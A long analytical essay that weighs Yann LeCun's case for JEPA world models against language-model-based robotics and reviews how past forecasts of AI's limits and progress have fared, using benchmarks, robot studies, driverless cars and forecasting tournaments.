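LeCun's best-known test in 2022 was a question about an object on a pushed table, which a chatbot could answer in words, but his tests now require a machine to act. He already had the concern behind them in 2022, when he discussed driving on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that a driver beside a cliff doesn't need to turn the wheel towards the edge to find out what would happen. But he also expected then that a machine's ignorance of the physical world would show when people asked about it, and he no longer relies on that expectation.

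Saying that language is easy and the world is hard is a bigger concession than it sounds. The older argument was that ordinary sentences depend on what people know from living among objects, so a system without that knowledge would fail at the sentences too. If language is easy, a system can apparently manage it without knowing much about the world. LeCun doesn't always make this concession. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language".

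LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated, so he doesn't require a body. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics because, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, manipulating symbols is itself the basis of reasoning in those fields. For everything else, he thinks machines need to predict the consequences of their actions. In late 2025, he left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build such machines, which gives him a financial interest in being right. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

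LeCun's evidence is a modern form of Moravec's paradox. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly acquire a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. LeCun says that a language model can pass the bar exam, but no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go, as a 10-year-old can. Moravec, like Brooks, explained the gap by the fact that perception and movement have been evolving for much longer than abstract thought.

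The paradox describes well which tasks have been hard for computers, but they could be hard for several reasons. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes the roboticist Martin Hebert on picking up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and its contact with the cup. A robot might drop the mug because it has no good model of the world, because its fingers have a poor sense of touch, or because nobody has recorded enough people picking up mugs. LeCun mainly blames the lack of a good world model.

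### How many bytes a child sees

LeCun often supports his case by comparing what a four-year-old has seen with what a language model has read. He has changed the numbers considerably since 2024. The first column below uses figures from his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The second uses figures from Gamble's interview, except for the number of tokens, which comes from TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*.

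| | 2024 estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second from the eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Bytes seen | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tokens of training text | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes of training text | 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes seen per byte of text | about 58 | about 1 |

The multiplication is correct in both columns, and the newer figure for the eyes is more plausible. It assumes a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying one byte per second. This is close to a 2006 estimate by Kristin Koch and colleagues, who used recordings of guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends about 10 million bits, or 1.25 million bytes, per second. But the child's advantage disappears on these numbers, so the byte count no longer supports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the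 biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He may still be right, and he was still making the argument in July 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn. By LeCun's newer method, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in about 7 billion bytes, while the sentence "the stove is hot" is 16 bytes long. Lex Fridman similarly objected in 2024 that language is already highly compressed. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate record of perceptions and mental models, and that people use mental models without words when they build something or grab an object. His reply is good, but it is about what text leaves out, which a count of bytes can't measure.

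Children born blind receive none of the visual bytes in the table, yet they learn to talk and to handle objects. So vision on this scale can't be necessary, although touch and movement might be. One of Meta's video models, discussed below, was trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and it can't clear a table. If machines lack something that children have, it probably isn't the quantity of visual data. LeCun's other argument, about how machines learn from such data, is much stronger.

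### Why video is harder to predict than text

A language model chooses its next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 and can give each one a probability. But even a small grey image of 100 × 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun calls a probability distribution over all possible video frames mathematically intractable. He adds that sensors are noisy and show only part of a situation, which makes much of the next frame unpredictable in principle. For example, as a camera pans across a room, nobody could predict the texture of the carpet.

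LeCun gave Gamble the example of a pen balanced upright on a hand. It will fall when released, but nobody knows in which direction. Suppose it falls to the left or the right equally often, and a system has to predict each pixel with the smallest average squared error. Its best prediction is the average of the two outcomes, an image with a faint pen on each side, which never happens. LeCun says he spent about ten years failing to make this kind of prediction work. On a September slide, LeCun (2025) wrote that generative architectures "DO NOT Work for Images and video".

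LeCun's claim is too strong if it means that machines can't generate plausible video. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, can show a pen falling left in one video and right in another without listing every possible frame. But a system that learns to generate video may not learn how things behave. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real physical events and had several video generators continue the recordings. The generators' physical accuracy was poor and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked, which supports LeCun on this point.

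### How a joint-embedding world model works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every detail. A version for a robot learns from recordings of frames and actions:

1. A neural network called the encoder, E, turns the current frame xₜ into a list of numbers, zₜ = E(xₜ).
2. A second network, the predictor P, uses zₜ and the robot's action aₜ to predict the next list, ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ).
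3. An encoder turns the frame that actually came next into its own list, E(xₜ₊₁).
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the two lists, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − E(xₜ₊₁)‖².

The encoder can leave out whatever the predictor can't predict. The list might record that the pen ends up lying flat but not which way it points, and the prediction could then be exactly right. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without using the positions of individual molecules.

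This freedom also lets the networks reach zero loss without learning anything. If the encoder outputs the same list for every frame, the predictor is always right. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to produce the target lists with a copy of the encoder that changes slowly. Newer methods add a penalty when the lists for different frames are too similar. Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, an automatic summary of a podcast interview, reports that it is still unclear why the slow copy works, and that nobody can yet directly measure how much information an encoder keeps.

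To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal and encodes it. The program then tries many sequences of actions inside the predictor and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The robot performs the first action, looks again and repeats the process. LeCun considers this kind of search essential to intelligence and says a pure language model doesn't do it. The taxi model that learned to predict its own internal states gives LeCun's approach some independent support.

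The best-documented result for robots comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025. After learning from a million hours of video, the model needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of actions. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data, picking up and placing a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. A controller that planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, never completed the task and took about four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. However, Meta's researchers had to supply pictures of intermediate steps as well as the goal, and the model was sensitive to the camera's position.

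A much smaller model called LeWorldModel followed in March 2026. According to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, it has 15 million parameters, learns directly from pixels and succeeds 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, a simulation in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into position. It plans up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. These results are encouraging for the method, but moving a cup or a simulated block is far simpler than filling a dishwasher.

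### Robots that start from a language model

Many robot developers have used an approach that LeCun rejects. They take a language model that has also learned from images and train it further to output movements, producing a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented each movement of a robot arm as a short string of numbers, which it could write like any other text. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 32% for an earlier controller that had not learned from the same web data.

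RT-2 could also use knowledge that was missing from its robot recordings. When it needed an improvised hammer, it chose a rock, and when someone told it to move a banana to the sum of two plus one, it moved the banana to the number 3. A version that learned from the robot recordings alone did far worse. This is good evidence that what a model learns from the web can guide a robot's arm. Seeing that a rock can serve as a hammer is also the sort of affordance that Glenberg and Robertson thought word statistics couldn't capture. But RT-2 had learned from pictures too, so this knowledge may not have come from text.

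In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on two-armed wheeled robots in homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in sinks and picked clothes up off bedroom floors. After training on about 100 homes, the model did about as well in a new home as a version that had trained there. Leaving the web data out of training hurt performance most with unfamiliar kinds of objects, where general knowledge should help. However, the chores were familiar, and the company was testing its own product.

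Other tests gave lower figures. In more than 300 trials run by University of Pennsylvania researchers in 2025, an earlier model from the same company completed about 42% of the average task. In that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, a set of 50 long household chores in simulation, the winning team built on π0.5 and scored 26%, even with partial credit. In January 2026, the company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes. The task is one of LeCun's own examples, but a single video doesn't show how often the robot succeeds or how quickly it learned.

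According to 鉅亨網, LeCun told an interviewer that VLAs have basically failed because each new task requires many expensive demonstrations. The results in new homes show that developers don't need new demonstrations for every kitchen. They are weaker evidence about entirely new tasks, where his objection still has some force. Gamble reports that the company Generalist trains its models on roughly 500,000 hours of everyday activity recorded with wearable devices. That is about 31 times the waking life of a four-year-old, so even if the approach succeeds, the models will have learned less efficiently than a child does.

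### Moved cameras and ignored instructions

High success rates in the laboratory can hide serious weaknesses. VLATest, a 2025 study of seven VLAs, found that changes in lighting or camera angle reduced success considerably. Later that year, two other groups altered LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which leading models scored above 90%. In one of these studies, LIBERO-Plus, modest changes, such as to the camera's position and the robot's starting pose, cut success from 95% to below 30%.

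Rewording the instructions hardly affected the models in LIBERO-Plus, but further tests showed that they tended to ignore the instructions altogether. The other study, LIBERO-PRO, found models that still reached for the usual place after researchers replaced the target object, and that made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish.

The pattern resembles BERT's failure on HANS, where the model could do well on the training examples without using much grammar. If each practice scene appears with only one instruction, a robot controller can do well in training without using the instruction. These studies show that a score of 95% may come largely from repeating practised movements, but not that VLAs in general can't follow instructions. RT-2 clearly could follow some. JEPA models have this problem too, as V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to the camera shows.

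### Physics and space without hands

Since a robot can fail for mechanical reasons, researchers also test physical understanding with videos alone. In the IntPhys test, each possible event has an impossible counterpart, such as an object that vanishes while it is behind a screen. Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, measured the first V-JEPA model's prediction error on each video. If the error is larger for the impossible video, the model has in a sense correctly distinguished the two events.

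V-JEPA passed 98% of these comparisons in 2025, while a system that predicted pixels and several language models with vision scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is the clearest evidence for LeCun's method. But V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62% on two similar tests. A few months later, Meta published IntPhys 2, which has more complicated scenes. Current video models scored at or near chance on it, while people were almost always right. These results indicate that learning to predict in a representation space teaches a model some physics, but far less than people know.

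Language models have had more success with questions about space. In VSI-Bench, a model watches a video of an indoor space and answers questions about distances, sizes and routes. In late 2024, people scored 79% and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45%. A year later, a much smaller model called Cambrian-S scored 67.5% after training on 590,000 examples of spatial questions. This suggests that much of the original gap came from a lack of suitable training data, not from the architecture. But some of the gain may not depend on watching the video, because a model can estimate the size of a kitchen from what kitchens are usually like.

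Models can also still fail questions in plain text. 鉅亨網 reports that many language models, when told that a car wash is 100 metres away and asked whether to walk, recommend walking because it is close, overlooking that the car has to get there too. The article attributes this to a missing model of physical causes. But most questions about walking 100 metres are about distance, so the mistake could also come from a habit of answering the usual question, like GPT-3's mistake of treating grape juice as deadly. If a model answered correctly after a reminder to consider the purpose of the trip, it would already have had the relevant fact.

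### Cars without drivers

LeCun's remark about cars is correct but easy to misread. Engineers grade driving automation from level zero to level five. A level-five car could drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions, and none exists. A level-four car needs no driver within set areas and conditions, and such cars are already in commercial service. In February 2026, Waymo reported 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

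By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The cars still have trouble in unusual situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and later that month many of its cars stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco.

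In Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or industrial sensor data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he blamed this for the lack of level-five (fully self-driving) cars. Waymo's success doesn't refute him, because its cars also rely on laser sensors, detailed maps and years of engineering. But it doesn't support the view that safe driving requires a machine that learns to drive as a teenager does, either.

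LeCun's comparison also exaggerates how quickly people learn. Britain's driving agency says that learners who pass typically have about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of practice, far more than the "few hours" he mentioned in Seoul. By then they have also spent 17 years watching things move, which is his point. Driverless cars still support his claim if it is about how much practice a machine needs, but they already count against it if it is about whether machines can drive well on ordinary city streets.

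### Forecasts with dates

LeCun's most precise forecast is about what other people will think. In June 2026, 鉅亨網 quoted him as saying that the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone by early 2027. The original interview is *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning published on 15 May 2026. The episode's description gives a narrower forecast, that the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027. He added that this doesn't mean a solution will exist by then.

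In October 2025, ZDNet Korea (2025) quoted him as saying that AI centred on language models would reach its limits within five years and that world models would take over. At Brown, he said that AI would at best be "on a good path" to human-level intelligence within five years. Observer reports that in June 2026 he ruled out "a country of geniuses in a data center" for the following year. According to Video Highlight's automatic summary, he expected demonstrations of world models in robotics, industrial control and health care within 12 to 18 months of the May interview.

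None of these comes with a test. The last two columns below suggest some.

| Forecast | Due | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The need for a new paradigm is obvious | Early 2027 | Most leading developers say that language models can't reach human-level AI and move their main research budgets elsewhere | Most still say that extending language models is the main route, and fund it accordingly |
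| Working demonstrations of world models | May to November 2027 | Outside researchers reproduce useful results in all three fields | No such results, or only simulations and company videos |
| No "country of geniuses" | End of 2027 | AI systems still depend on people to direct and correct most expert work | Large numbers of AI systems do expert work across many fields without such help |
| Language models reach their limits and world models take over | October 2030 | Progress on new tasks stalls despite more data and computing power, and JEPA-like systems lead | Systems built around language models keep improving and lead on physical tasks too |
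| At best on a good path to human-level AI | April 2031 | Machines still fall short of people in many areas | A system matches people across physical and intellectual tasks |

The first forecast could come true even if LeCun is wrong about language models, since people in the industry could change their minds for bad reasons. If "everyone" is meant literally, a single prominent dissenter would make the forecast false.

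The contest in 2030 will be hard to judge unless both sides agree on what a world model is. LeCun complains that the term is becoming a buzzword, ABC News reports. Google DeepMind applies it to Genie 3, which generates interactive scenes frame by frame, and in February 2026 Waymo announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3. LeCun uses the term more strictly, but he also expects language models to remain as an interface. A robot that took instructions through a language model and planned with a JEPA could therefore count as a success for either side. To tell which side it supported, researchers would have to remove each part in turn and measure how much worse the robot became.

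## What the record says about forecasts of the next limit

LeCun's forecasts about the physical world follow a series of failed forecasts about language, including his own about the object on the table. Sceptics have repeatedly named a task that text-trained systems then learned to do, which is some reason to expect the new forecasts to fail too. But a bad argument for one limit isn't necessarily evidence against a different one. GPT-3's ability to add three and five, for example, doesn't help a robot load a dishwasher. Which consideration matters more for a particular forecast depends largely on why the earlier ones failed.

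### Why the earlier arguments failed

Some of the failed arguments inferred what machines need from how children learn. Bender and Koller cited toddlers who learn words from people who share their attention, and Bisk and colleagues wrote that nobody can learn language from the radio. Both claims may be right about people, but a ten-year-old has heard well under 100 million words, and a method that fails for a child may work for a model with 100,000 times as much text. Comparisons with children are good evidence that machines learn inefficiently, but not good evidence that they will fail.

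Others claimed that text lacks some piece of information, without measuring whether it does. LeCun said that no text explains what happens to an object on a pushed table. Glenberg and Robertson were more careful, because they tested one statistical model before drawing a conclusion about word statistics in general. But one method may find information in text that another missed, as GPT-3 partly did.

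A third group predicted how models would perform based on a definition. The clearest case is Bender and Koller's prediction about simple sums. Their definition of meaning could be right even if the prediction is wrong, because the definition doesn't determine which tasks require a link to something outside language.

All of these arguments have current versions. LeCun argues from how children learn, both in the comparison reported in TNW's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* and in his comparison with teenage drivers. According to the Financial News (2025), he told a symposium in Seoul that "Text alone cannot achieve human-level AI". This implies that text lacks something essential, which his count of bytes can't show. Gamble summarises his view as the claim that systems trained to predict discrete tokens have no understanding of the world. If that is supposed to follow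 from the training objective alone, the inference repeats the redescription fallacy.

Other current claims rest on measurements, such as the video models' poor scores on IntPhys 2 and the robot controllers' failures after modest changes to the scene. These are much better reasons to expect difficulty, but GPT-2's wrong sums were also a measurement. A test shows what a system can't do now, but we need a correct explanation of the failure to know whether later systems will have the same problem. Dreyfus correctly explained Cyc's failure as a problem of relevance.

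### How much a poor record should count

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to turn a record into a probability. If k of n earlier predictions held, the chance that the next one holds is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before anyone looks at the record. This has the same effect as adding to the record one imaginary prediction that held and one that failed. With no record, the rule gives a probability of 1/2.

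As an invented example, suppose people remember ten predicted limits on AI, one of which held. The rule then gives the next limit about a 17% chance of holding. If four more limits also held but nobody recorded them, counting them would raise the chance to about 38%, although nothing about the machines has changed.

| Invented record | Held | Total | Chance that the next limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
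| The predictions people remember | 1 | 10 | 2/12, about 17% |
| With four forgotten predictions that held | 5 | 14 | 6/16, about 38% |
| With four forgotten predictions that failed | 1 | 14 | 2/16, about 13% |
| Only the remembered predictions about physical tasks | 1 | 2 | 2/4, or 50% |

Failed predictions about AI's limits are easier to remember because a chatbot that answers a question it supposedly couldn't makes a better story than a robot that still can't do what someone said it couldn't. A prediction that machines will never do something can also be proven wrong but never conclusively proven right, so a list of settled "never" predictions will contain only failures, even if most such predictions are right. Forgotten failures would lower the estimated failure rate, and people make plenty of casual remarks about what AI can't do that nobody checks later.

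The last row shows a different problem. Laplace's rule treats all the predictions as members of one class. But a limit caused by missing information in text may disappear when a model learns from video, while a limit caused by a robot's clumsy fingers won't. Separating these into classes makes sense, but each class then has few members, and with only two, the result depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption. The predictions also aren't independent. If nine failed because they all assumed that text contains little information about the world, they are closer to one failed argument than to nine.

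So the record isn't enough to reliably estimate the probability that LeCun's forecasts are right. But it is a good reason to give very little weight to a predicted limit supported only by a comparison with children, an unmeasured gap in the data or a definition. A predicted limit that has a measured failure and a plausible explanation behind it should be judged mostly on those.

### Optimists have been wrong too

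People who predicted that AI would succeed have also made serious mistakes, so the failed limits don't show that such predictions are always safer. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody objected, including Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading researchers who shared the stage with Hinton.

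Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. These figures make Hinton's advice look very bad. They are less direct evidence about his prediction, which Gans treats separately from the advice, because hospitals could still need radiologists for other work even if software read scans better than people.

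According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed of change, though not its direction. His forecast and those of the sceptics about language both rested on a weak assumption about what the work requires. He inferred from success at one task that a machine would soon take over a whole job, while the sceptics inferred that a machine would fail at a whole range of tasks because it lacked something they considered necessary.

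Other bold forecasts did no better. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, five of its 11 forecasts had a verdict, and only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Hinton's remark and three forecasts that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents. Laplace's rule would give the next such forecast a 2/7 chance of coming true, or about 29%. But loud predictions tend to be extreme, so selection again biases the record, this time against the optimists.

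A more careful optimistic forecast did better. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the figure depends on how they average the predictions, but they overestimated the pace of progress by much less than many other forecasters underestimated it.

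### What happened when forecasters gave numbers

Forecasts with numbers and dates avoid much of the selection problem because they are on record before anyone knows the answer. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks (standard tests). One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, of which the best system at the time solved 6.9%. The first results came in June 2022.

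| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, described progress on the MATH dataset as "much faster than predicted". At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do. Failed predictions of this kind are rarely recorded. The forecasters expected a score of 52% by mid-2025, but a public forecasting question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed with a score of 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested whether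 systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

Some forecasters adjusted. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that his own forecasts for June 2023 and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were reasonably accurate on MATH and MMLU. The June 2023 forecasts from Hypermind, the platform he had originally paid, were again far too low on MMLU. He noted that experts who registered formal predictions did better than he would have expected from informal conversations with them.

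The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions mostly about world events. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the results of the first 38 questions to resolve. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

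An unlikely event can occur even when the forecast was sound, and these four outcomes were related, since better language models contributed to all of them. But the forecasters also overestimated carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

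People who expected rapid progress in AI made better forecasts over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
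| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Even these forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, though the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. They overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. An earlier review, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), covered 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

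In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert seems to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

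A reader of that report pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. This makes the result less dramatic than it looks, but it fits the general pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute's panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

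The largest recent miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the result. He finds that most groups expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, while AI company leaders expected slightly faster progress. This conclusion suits Todd, who argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also lists his own forecasts that were too low. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

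These results are a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will stall on a particular benchmark, but they are weaker evidence about work that no benchmark covers. A program can usually check a benchmark's answers, which makes it easier for developers to train models to do well on it. Developers get much less of this automatic feedback from a home robot or a hospital department.

### Other candidates for the next limit

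Some people expect the next limit to be reliability over long tasks. LeCun proposed a mechanism for this in talks in 2023. If a system has a chance e of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. The formula can be checked, since it implies that doubling the length of a task should square the success rate.

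OpenAI's data on its own research allow a rough check of the formula. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents working without help in October 2026 completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that rate, as the formula does when task length doubles, predicts 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but agents completed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% for the longer ones, and the actual rate was 13%. Success may fall more slowly than the formula implies because agents notice and correct some of their mistakes. It may also be because the tasks vary, since agents completed 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models for users. If some kinds of long task are easy, the average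 will fall slowly even if agents never correct anything.

Most jobs require people to complete more than half of their tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined, since the benchmark times come from generally skilled people and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. But the remaining gap is large, and Naam finds that it is growing.

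Judgment is another candidate for the next limit. The benchmark behind those estimates comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its November 2026 update appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

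Reinforcement learning has greatly improved coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. This explains the current measured gap in judgment well, but it doesn't show that the gap will last, since developers may find better ways to reward good judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found no sign of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months. METR said it had little confidence in this conclusion, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the review was published.

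Learning during use is the least tested of the proposed limits. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't improve with practice as a new employee does. Vox quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that human workers pick up "small improvements and efficiencies" and sees no easy way to give models this ability. His description of current models is largely right, but the prediction is again an inference from how people learn to what a machine needs. A model might get much of the same benefit from keeping notes or rereading earlier work. Researchers could measure this by giving an agent 100 related tasks in a row and comparing its results on the last 20 with those of a copy that had not done the first 80.

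### What a useful forecast would contain

A useful forecast of a limit names a task that someone can check. The forum post *Hurtling through 2026* grades such forecasts. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems did, with perfect scores. Another was that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as a particular existing game. According to the post, this had not yet happened. The Olympiad forecast is easier to grade, but the game forecast is also specific enough to argue about sensibly.

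The forecast also needs a date, because without one it could be proved wrong but never right. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives an 85% probability that an AI system will exceed 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. A forecast of a limit could take the same form but predict that no system will exceed a given score by the date. LeCun's October 2025 forecast has a date but no clear task. ZDNet Korea reported him as saying that language models will reach their limits within five years, while the Financial News quoted him as saying "LLMs will become obsolete within five years". Language models could stop improving by 2030 and still be widely used, so one version could be true and the other false.

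A forecaster also has to specify the class of system beforehand, because "language model" can mean anything from a text-only model to part of a robot's controller. Otherwise, if any of these systems succeeds, people will argue about whether it counts.

Finally, the forecast should state a mechanism, because that determines what people can learn from the result. Suppose someone predicts that, by the end of 2028, no text-only model will match the average adult on 200 unpublished questions about unfamiliar bodily movements, because people rarely write down how they move. A text-only model that passed the test by then would refute the forecast. If all such models failed, but extra training on written descriptions of movement greatly improved their scores, that would support the mechanism.
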